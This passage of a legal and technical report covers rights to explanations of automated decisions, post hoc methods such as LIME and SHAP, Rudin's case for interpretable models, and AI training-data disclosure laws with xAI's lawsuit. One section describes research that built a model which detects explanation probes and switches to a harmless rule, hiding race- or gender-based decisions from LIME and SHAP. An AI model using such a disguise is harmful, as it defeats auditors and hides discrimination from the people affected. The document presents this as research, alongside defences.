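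"Parameters" might mean only the factors in the model, but for a scorecard it could mean the table of points. The regulations appear to let businesses withhold trade secrets, so a lender would probably refuse to disclose the table. Many borrowers may not be covered by the rules at all, because California's privacy law exempts much of the information that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's law applies to kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

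### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026). The legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. According to the National Law Review, a federal court stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026 at the joint request of xAI and the state's attorney general. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado hits reset*, 2026).

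Colorado's new law is narrower than its old one but covers more decisions than California's. It applies to organisations of any size, and to insurance and essential government services as well as the fields on California's list. It covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. The duty to explain arises after an "adverse outcome", which, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), includes a materially worse price as well as a refusal.

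The deployer then has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the system's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the bill. The person can ask for the personal data the system used, have factual errors corrected, and request human review. Zweifel-Keegan notes that she can't demand that a prediction or score be corrected.

The legislature left the details of the disclosure to the attorney general, whose draft rules of August 2026 required much more than a description of the system's role. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026), deployers would have to state specifically the principal reasons for the outcome. The law firm warned employers that they could not use a vendor's tool for employment decisions in Colorado if the vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an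 individual output. The draft thus extended the position of the withdrawn 2022 circular from lending to hiring.

The attorney general's office revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules, which may treat reasons differently. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the final rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

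Colorado's disclosure provisions do not require a deployer to reveal a trade secret, according to IRMI's *Colorado automated decision making law deployer obligations*. This exception should not excuse a deployer from giving its reasons, because lenders have given theirs for decades without revealing their formulas. A deployer could still use it to withhold weights and cut-offs, and the applicant could not challenge the trade secret claim in court herself. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation first.

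Early enforcement will probably be light, because the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties.

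| | Who can get an explanation | What it must contain | From when | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Anyone refused credit or subject to other adverse action on it | The principal reasons | In force | No duty to reveal the formula |
| FCRA | Anyone refused credit partly because of a credit score | The score and up to four or five key factors | In force | No duty to reveal the formula |
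| California | Anyone subject to a covered decision made without human involvement, on request | How the system processed her information, with the parameters and output | 1 January 2027 | Apparently exempt |
| Colorado | Anyone with an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | The system's role and, in the August draft, the principal reasons | 1 January 2027 | Exempt |

### What the applicant with 80 points would learn

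Under Regulation B, the lender would have to give her two reasons, "debt" and "income". These would remove some of the secrecy, and she needs no training to understand them. She still would not know that she was 25 points short or how much less debt would have been enough. Under the FCRA, she would get similar information about a credit bureau she may never have dealt with. Under California's rules, she might also learn that her score was 80, if no exemption applied and nobody at the lender had reviewed the decision.

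All these rules reduce the expertise gap by keeping the message short or requiring plain language. But the words "debt" and "income" would not let anyone check the calculation, and neither would a counterfactual under the GDPR.

Colorado's right to see and correct the data removes secrecy about the data itself, which reason codes leave in place. Suppose the lender had recorded another person's debts under the applicant's name. "Debt" would accurately state why the scorecard refused her, but she would discover the mistake only by seeing the figure the scorecard used.

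Only Regulation B and Colorado's August draft address intrinsic opacity, because they require decision-makers to give principal reasons however complex the model is. But this requirement is weak in practice. The lender with the 500-tree model can always choose a method that produces four plausible factors, and the applicant can't tell from the letter whether another method would have produced a different four.

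## Can a complex scoring model be explained, or should it be replaced by a simpler one?

A lender that scores applicants with 500 decision trees has to compute its principal reasons with a separate method after scoring, because it cannot read them directly off the model. Computer scientists call the result a post hoc explanation. Many of these methods need only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to the model and see the outputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post hoc explanations, because organisations could use models that people can read directly.

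### How the methods work

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula for people who closely resemble the applicant. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's data by adding random noise to each fact.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the applicant.
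4. Fit a linear formula with few factors to the recorded scores, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe it, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, each x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is the copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of factors in g.

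Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a team's winnings among its players. In a scoring model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the score the model would give with no information about her. Suppose a model uses two inputs, income and address (the scores in this example are invented).

| Facts the model has | Approval score |
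|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Address | 0.50 |
| Income and address | 0.80 |

Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if the model already has the address. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the facts could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are one half:

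- Income: ½ (0.60 − 0.50) + ½ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20
- Address: ½ (0.50 − 0.50) + ½ (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.10

The two values add up to 0.30, the full increase from 0.50 to 0.80. Address adds nothing on its own, so its value is 0.10, half of the 0.20 that the two facts add only in combination.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP, the usual software for this method, fills each gap with values from a background dataset, such as a sample of other applicants. The number of combinations doubles with every input, and for the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's welfare model it has 95 digits. SHAP therefore generally estimates each input's contribution from a sample of combinations, although a special version for decision trees can compute it exactly.

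Fitting a LIME-style formula to the same four scores gives income 0.20 and address 0.10 again if all four scores count equally. If each missing fact halves a score's weight, income gets 0.23 and address 0.13. Both results are valid. They differ because of how quickly the weights fall as facts go missing, which someone has to decide.

Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision, for example $1,000 less debt, rather than dividing up the score. Whoever runs the search must first define "smallest", which means deciding whether $1,000 of debt is a bigger change than another year in the same job. Anyone who can run the model can easily verify the result, which may be all that EU law requires under paragraph 62 of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

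### A model built to deceive

LIME and SHAP explain a model largely from its output on altered copies of real records, and Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest firm can exploit this. Random noise produces improbable people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and a program can learn to recognise them. The team trained such a detector and used it to switch between two decision rules. When a record looked real, the system decided by race alone, or by gender alone for loan applicants. When it looked like an altered copy, the system used a harmless rule. The explanations from LIME and SHAP were therefore based mostly on the harmless rule.

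The team tried this on records of 6,172 defendants COMPAS had scored, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants, holding back a tenth of each dataset for testing. Without the disguise, race or gender was the most important factor in the explanations. The table shows the share of test cases in which the disguise removed that factor from first place.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
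|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool than these figures suggest. When the harmless rule used two irrelevant factors instead of one, the disguise worked in only 67 percent of COMPAS cases. The system built to fool SHAP also sometimes misclassified real people as altered copies, so it applied the racist rule to only 91 percent of the defendants, compared with 100 percent for the system built to fool LIME.

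The experiment shows that an explanation with no sign of bias is poor evidence that a model is unbiased, but not that any firm has disguised a biased model this way. A regulator could easily counter the attack by comparing the model's decisions on real black and white defendants, which would immediately reveal a rule based on race without any explanation method. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence against the same attack.

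### Honest models with conflicting explanations

A more common problem, which requires no deception, is that two methods can explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had often seen this happen. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

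The team then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, and measured whether the methods picked the same top factors, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with twenty inputs, and even more on news text, where most pairs put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, but two methods that rank single pixels produced rankings with almost nothing in common.

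More training would not obviously help, because the people who struggled were already experts. The team showed researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 percent of the answers, they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

Explanations can conflict without being wrong, because the methods measure different things. Some measure how far the score would move if a fact changed slightly, and others measure how much the fact contributed compared with other people's data. The problem arises even with a scorecard, which only adds points. When SHAP is applied to a scorecard, it matches one of the two average-based benchmarks in the commentary to Regulation B, depending on whether its background data cover all applicants or only those who just passed. But a borrower with a scorecard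 can ignore both rankings and look at the points, whereas a model made of 500 decision trees offers nothing comparable.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ask what happens when the party that chooses the method has a stake in the answer. Engineers who want to debug their own model have every reason to pick the most revealing explanation. A bank whose customer may challenge a refusal has a reason to pick the least contestable one, and it has plenty to choose from:

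- Four methods gave four different accounts of one prediction about one person. In one of them the first of twelve inputs had a large effect, while in another the ninth mattered most.
- Each applicant in the German credit data had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations.
- Two models made the same prediction for 94 percent of cases in a diabetes dataset, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for each.
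- In a constructed example, changing SHAP's background data moved almost all the credit from one factor to another.

In their most damaging example, which uses breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier that was 96 percent accurate were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. So a plausible explanation may not even show that the model learned anything.

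Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are trivial or harmful when the parties have opposing interests, and that an examiner with enough access to check them would do better to test the model directly. The argument is convincing for rankings of factors, because there is no correct ranking to check the bank's against. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have led to approval. If $1,000 less debt would have meant approval, that is true even if the bank chose to mention it, and the borrower can act on it. But the bank can still choose which true counterfactuals to disclose. It can tell the borrower about the debt and omit that a different postcode would also have been enough, so she learns how to get a loan next time but not that she may have grounds to contest this refusal.

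A regulator could limit this discretion by prescribing the method, its settings and the background data in advance. Lenders could then no longer pick the method that suits them, but they would still choose the model, which also affects the explanation. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would reduce confusion for data scientists, but two methods can agree and both leave out what the borrower needs to know.

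Language models complicate the question further because they can write their own reasons. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) had five models justify fixed decisions about credit, hiring, medical triage and legal risk, changing only the details that signalled a person's gender, race, age or religion. The paired explanations differed in length by about 30 words on average. The test ignored the direction of each difference, so nearly any variation would have counted as statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that a particular group gets worse explanations, but it does show that the wording of a model's reasons can vary even when the decision and the relevant facts stay the same.

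### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from a point of logic. If an explanation matched a model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and throw the model away. A simplified account must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model for 90 percent of applicants, it misleads one in ten, and none of them can tell whether she is that one. (This applies to accounts of the whole model. A counterfactual about one person can be exactly right without reproducing anything else.)

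Rudin proposes using models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, for example a few if-then rules or a short table of points. There is no general definition, because what counts as readable depends on the field. Finding a good model of this kind is a mathematical problem in its own right. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, searches for the list of rules that minimises

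share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this model in under a minute:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
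- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the simpler model is as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. It is also easy to challenge, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for an 18-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age with no record. In *Loomis*, the court could not establish how COMPAS used sex.

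Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because, when data is limited, many different models are usually almost equally accurate, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. In 2018, the American scoring company FICO asked entrants in a credit-scoring competition to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly, and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. In an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by understanding its models well enough to find faults in the data.

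Rudin concedes that readable models take more skill and computing effort to build, and that a company can't easily sell licences for four lines of text. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models are often more accurate, and a difference of one percentage point amounts to 10,000 decisions over a million loan applications. They also cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. If many models are equally good, a lender could pick the readable one whose reasons look best, though those reasons would at least be the ones the model used. Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well readable models work when the parties have opposing interests.

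### How simple models compare with COMPAS

The best-known evidence for simple models comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid at Dartmouth College. They showed web users short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the users saw seven facts about each defendant, whereas COMPAS collects 137. Two facts, age and number of prior convictions, were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy.

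In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment, got nearly the same results, and fitted a logistic regression to the facts the web users had seen.

| Method of prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting no new offence | 52% |
| Web users, on average (Dressel and Farid) | 62% |
| Web users (Lin and colleagues) | 64% |
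| COMPAS | 65% |
| Web users' pooled answers (Dressel and Farid) | 67% |
| Logistic regression (Lin and colleagues) | 68% |

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment favoured the web users. It showed them only facts known to predict reoffending, told them after each answer whether they were right, and paid a bonus for accuracy above 65 percent. A judge gets a thick file full of irrelevant detail and seldom learns whether the defendant reoffended. The critics also pointed out that COMPAS was still more accurate than the average web user, and that probation officers use such tools to plan treatment as well as to predict crime.

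Lin and colleagues' other tests largely support the first complaint. When the task was to predict rearrest for violent crime, which occurred for only 11 percent of defendants, web users without feedback were right 60 percent of the time and COMPAS 89 percent. But the complaint concerns human judgement and doesn't affect the comparison between simple and complicated models, since the logistic regression also scored 89 percent.

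Adding ten facts about each offender from a different risk tool, such as employment and substance use, made a logistic regression better at ranking people by risk, though its yes-or-no predictions barely improved. Two facts may therefore be too few when officials have to decide who needs supervision most, but even a model with fifteen inputs can be written as a table of points.

The contrast between two facts and 137 is also somewhat exaggerated. Using the vendor's documentation, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) count 26 questionnaire items and two ages as inputs to the general reoffending score in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Rudin's other paper calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error. At that rate, with 28 inputs that affect the score, about a quarter of questionnaires would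 contain an error that could change it, which is still a lot for a document that can affect a prison term.

Rudin and colleagues cite other studies, not their own measurements, for the claim that simple models are as accurate as complicated ones. They tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside. According to its documentation, the score falls in a straight line with age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belong to people with no criminal record, should also form a straight line on a graph. Instead, the line bends at about ages 33 and 50. ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS scored black defendants higher even after allowing for age and criminal record, but its analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age. After Rudin and colleagues removed the curved effect of age, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the remaining score.

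They present this as a hypothesis, and it has to remain one while the formula is secret. They also had none of the defendants' answers about work, education or drug use, which feed into the score. Even if race had only a weak effect on the formula, the results would not necessarily be equal for black and white defendants. They found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of fairness. A simpler model makes such a disparity easier to trace but doesn't remove it.

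Secrecy can cause confusion even about a simple formula. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin infers from the documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it. A prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, found a mistake in his COMPAS form after the parole board had turned him down, but he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. A right to see and correct his data would not have been enough for him without access to the formula.

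### Where a simple model is enough

The evidence for simple models is strongest where the data are already a table of meaningful facts, such as missed payments or previous arrests, as they are for most credit, insurance and reoffending scores. In the Broward County data, every method gets about a third of cases wrong, probably because the facts on file don't determine who will reoffend, and a more complex formula can't add the missing information. Rotterdam's 500-tree model did little better than random selection, so the city gave up readability for almost no benefit.

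In such cases intrinsic opacity is mostly a choice, and SCHUFA's new score, with its twelve published criteria, comes close to demonstrating this. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because much of the research comes from Rudin, a committed advocate of interpretable models, and covers a handful of datasets. A lender with millions of records and hundreds of useful inputs may benefit from a complex model. Only the lender can easily check this, so it should have to demonstrate the benefit.

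Neural networks have a large advantage with photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone, because they build up their own features from millions of examples. Post hoc explanation methods are also at their weakest with this kind of data. Rudin gives the example of a picture of a husky in which the areas that supported the label "Siberian husky" were almost the same as those that supported "transverse flute", so they showed which parts of the picture the network used but not how it used them.

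For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. Such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. They reduce intrinsic opacity but do not eliminate it, because the measure of resemblance is still learned. An expert can see which two heads the network matched, but not why it counted them as similar.

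No table of points can replace a general-purpose language model, which has to handle requests that nobody listed in advance. Researchers have to inspect the model itself, with methods that differ from LIME and SHAP. But a lender rarely needs that generality to decide on a loan. It could use a language model to copy income and debts from an applicant's documents into a form, let the applicant check it, and then apply a scorecard. Any mistake by the language model would appear as a wrong figure on the form, and a person could follow the rest of the decision. If the lender instead lets the language model judge the whole application, it is also choosing to make the decision opaque.

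### Does the law require the simpler model?

The GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B do not expressly require a decision-maker to prefer a readable model to an equally accurate black box, although rules for particular sectors or public purchasers may go further. The closest GDPR provision is the principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. If a score with twelve inputs works as well as one with 250, there is a strong argument against collecting the rest. But the principle does not restrict how the model combines its inputs, so a lender could still feed all twelve into a model with 500 decision trees.

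Article 13 of the AI Act, the transparency rule for high-risk systems, does not prescribe a type of model. Bordt and colleagues, commenting on the draft, thought that a strict duty to explain would rule out black-box models, but the final Act does not ban them.

Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate principal reasons for adverse credit decisions. A lender can prove those reasons from a scorecard, but with a complex model it would have to defend the method, settings and background data used to derive them. A cautious lender might prefer the scorecard just to avoid that, but the regulation leaves the choice to the lender.

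The stronger of Rudin's two suggestions for changing this is to forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A legislature would have to define "equally well" carefully. In Lin and colleagues' data on violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, and so was predicting that nobody would reoffend. Under a rule based on accuracy alone, that useless prediction would count as an adequate replacement.

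The weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It would not ban any model or expose trade secrets, and it would cost little for a firm that already has the data. A regulator could then see how much accuracy each lender gained by using a model its customers cannot understand.

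## What must AI developers publish, and what may they withhold as trade secrets?

Lawmakers have required developers of general-purpose language models to publish documents such as descriptions of their training data and plans for preventing catastrophic harm, because these models have no equivalent of the one-page table in which a lender can publish its scorecard. Anyone can read these documents, including people about whom an AI system has never made a decision. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued California, arguing that some of this information is valuable only while it stays secret.

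### The four laws

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A developer whose system is available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the amount and kinds of data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer collected it. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since January 2022.

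AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence. But Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it has no exception for trade secrets. The law also has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law.

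California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce risks such as major loss of life or billion-dollar damage. Frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to state officials, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

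Both laws exempt trade secrets. Sokhansanj explains that under SB 53, developers may redact them from the documents they publish, and the state leaves them out of its public reports. A developer that redacts something must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. But the developer initially decides what to redact, whereas under the GDPR an authority or court decides on trade secret claims.

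Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including large language models. Their providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. In it, they must name large public datasets and the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content scraped, though smaller firms may list fewer domains. They must disclose much less about privately licensed data. According to a recital, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. Providers must also give information to companies that build on their models and prepare technical documentation for regulators, who must keep it confidential.

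| Law | What the public can read | What goes only to officials or business customers | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing | No exception |
| SB 53 | Safety framework | Incident reports | The developer may redact them |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports | Exempt |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation | The summary can stay general, and regulators keep the documentation confidential |

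### Why xAI says a summary can give away a secret

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It also published a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on.

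xAI's commercial argument in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is that models differ largely because their training data differ. Many developers who want legal text will collect it from the courts' websites. Fewer will think of the legal site Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and a developer that does may end up with a better model. A rival that learns the source's name can collect the same material without seeing the developer's files, so the name can be valuable even though the data are public.

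xAI said the same about the size of its datasets, which would show rivals what they lacked, and about its methods of cleaning data, which reflect its judgement of what improves a model. Consumers, it argued, could do little with any of this. They care how well a model performs, and xAI already publishes "model cards" with test results, including whether a model shows political bias. On this view a public summary is useful only to readers with technical training, and the most motivated of those work for competitors.

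Hattingh doubts that a summary at the level the law requires would reveal much. Suppose xAI has invented a rule for filtering data that makes training cheaper. It can truthfully publish that it filters its data without revealing the rule. AB 2013 also doesn't require a developer to disclose how it divides its data between the stages of training, which could be a real secret. This argument is harder to apply to the legal example, because the law does require developers to disclose the sources of their datasets. Whether a developer loses anything may depend on whether it can describe a source as "public legal websites" or has to write "Justia".

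### Property, speech and vagueness

xAI turned this argument into three constitutional claims. The first concerns property. Under the Takings Clause, the government must pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets can be property of this kind. xAI argued that the right to exclude others is the whole of a trade secret, so forced publication takes all of it. Hattingh knew of nobody who had won a trade secret case on that theory, which courts usually apply to tangible property such as land.

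xAI's alternative was that the law regulates its property so heavily that the effect is the same. Courts then weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of what the government did. Its most useful precedent is a federal appeals court's decision in 2002 against a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report their ingredients. The judges thought that a state which destroys valuable secrets should have to show more than a possible benefit. That law, however, asked for the ingredients of each brand, which is much closer to a recipe than a high-level summary is.

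On expectations, xAI said that it began work in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was just beginning then, so no developer could reasonably assume that none would follow. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, and that a company can avoid it by staying out. This argument works poorly for models released before the law passed, because their developers can no longer make that choice.

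The second claim is that the law compels xAI to speak. The result depends largely on which of three tests a court applies:

- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling state interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for limits on commercial speech, requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures about products or services. These need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

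xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that the state was favouring some viewpoints by exempting security and defence systems, and was trying to influence what models say by exposing data it considered biased. Sokhansanj finds the argument about exemptions weak, and notes that AB 2013 does not ask developers to report on bias at all.

xAI's third claim is that the law is vague. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". This criticism of the drafting is fair, but it weakens xAI's property claim. If a hundred words are enough, xAI can probably comply without revealing anything secret, and it conceded in its motion that yes-or-no answers to several of the twelve topics might not expose its secrets.

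### The March ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI won only on the preliminary question of whether it could sue. It faced a credible risk of enforcement because it had disclosed some information but clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state would not promise not to enforce the law against it.

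The property claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets. Its complaint described the industry and acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". The judge accepted that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret.

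Martell Chubbs lost his bid for the TrueAllele code for a similar lack of specifics. Requiring specifics is much fairer to the owner of a secret than it was to him, because he had never seen the code, whereas xAI knows exactly what it trained its models on. Judges can also let a company file such details under seal, so it can defend a secret without publishing it.

xAI came closer on free speech. The judge decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to PPC Land, he thought it "strained credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He also rejected the theory that the law was aimed at biased data, since the phrase xAI relied on came from a trade union federation's advocacy and not from the statute or a legislator. But he had too little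 evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. An injunction requires a likelihood.

On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He left open some questions about the law's reach, such as whether it covers systems a developer licenses from someone else.

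### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its opening brief, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had offered, and that the judge had acknowledged this was not enough. He should not, it said, have kept the law in force on the chance that the state would find a better reason later. California's answer, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that facts which help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech".

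Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label. The law makes food and drug companies list saturated fat and side effects because they would often prefer not to. Like California, the nonprofit asks for the *Zauderer* test. It adds that xAI's lawyers also compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when arguing about trade secrets.

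xAI's position on what consumers want has also shifted. In January it told Judge Bernal that most consumers care only about the end product. Two months later it urged the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. In that filing, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), it accepted that consumers "may well want to know" what data AI companies use, but called its training process its "secret sauce" and claimed a right to stay silent. It also warned that if reducing an imbalance of information is a good enough reason, a state could demand almost anything, including how a watchmaker sets its prices. That is its best argument on speech, because nearly every disclosure law reduces such an imbalance.

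The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, as well as rules on training data. The trade-secret exceptions in those three laws would help defend them against a property claim, but not against a company's argument that it should not have to publish a safety framework at all. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds to sue and delay such laws.

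### What companies have published

Other large developers have complied with AB 2013, and their summaries support California's claim that compliance need not be costly. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure covers all the company's systems together and lists broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and artificially generated (synthetic) data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. xAI's disclosure also lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Competitors could probably copy little from either disclosure.

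It is almost as difficult to see what anyone else could do with them. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok learned from her drawings will find no list of works to search, and "public internet data" neither includes nor excludes her website. Hattingh suggests several uses for training summaries, but most of them require more detail than these companies have given:

| Question | What a reader would need | Is a broad category enough? |
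|---|---|---|
| Is the model's knowledge out of date? | The end date of collection for each model | No |
| Did the developer train on users' information? | A yes or no, and preferably which users | Partly |
| Do the model's test scores reflect memory rather than ability? | Named datasets, to compare with the test questions | No |
| Could someone have planted harmful material in the data? | Named sources | No |

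The third question also bears on xAI's claim that model cards serve consumers better than facts about data. If test questions were in the training data, a model can score well by repeating answers from that data, so readers need to know something about the data to decide how far to trust the card. Researchers who supported California warned in a brief, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that undisclosed data can conceal contaminated tests, personal information and illegal material. They are right, but a summary that lists only "public internet data" can conceal all of these too.

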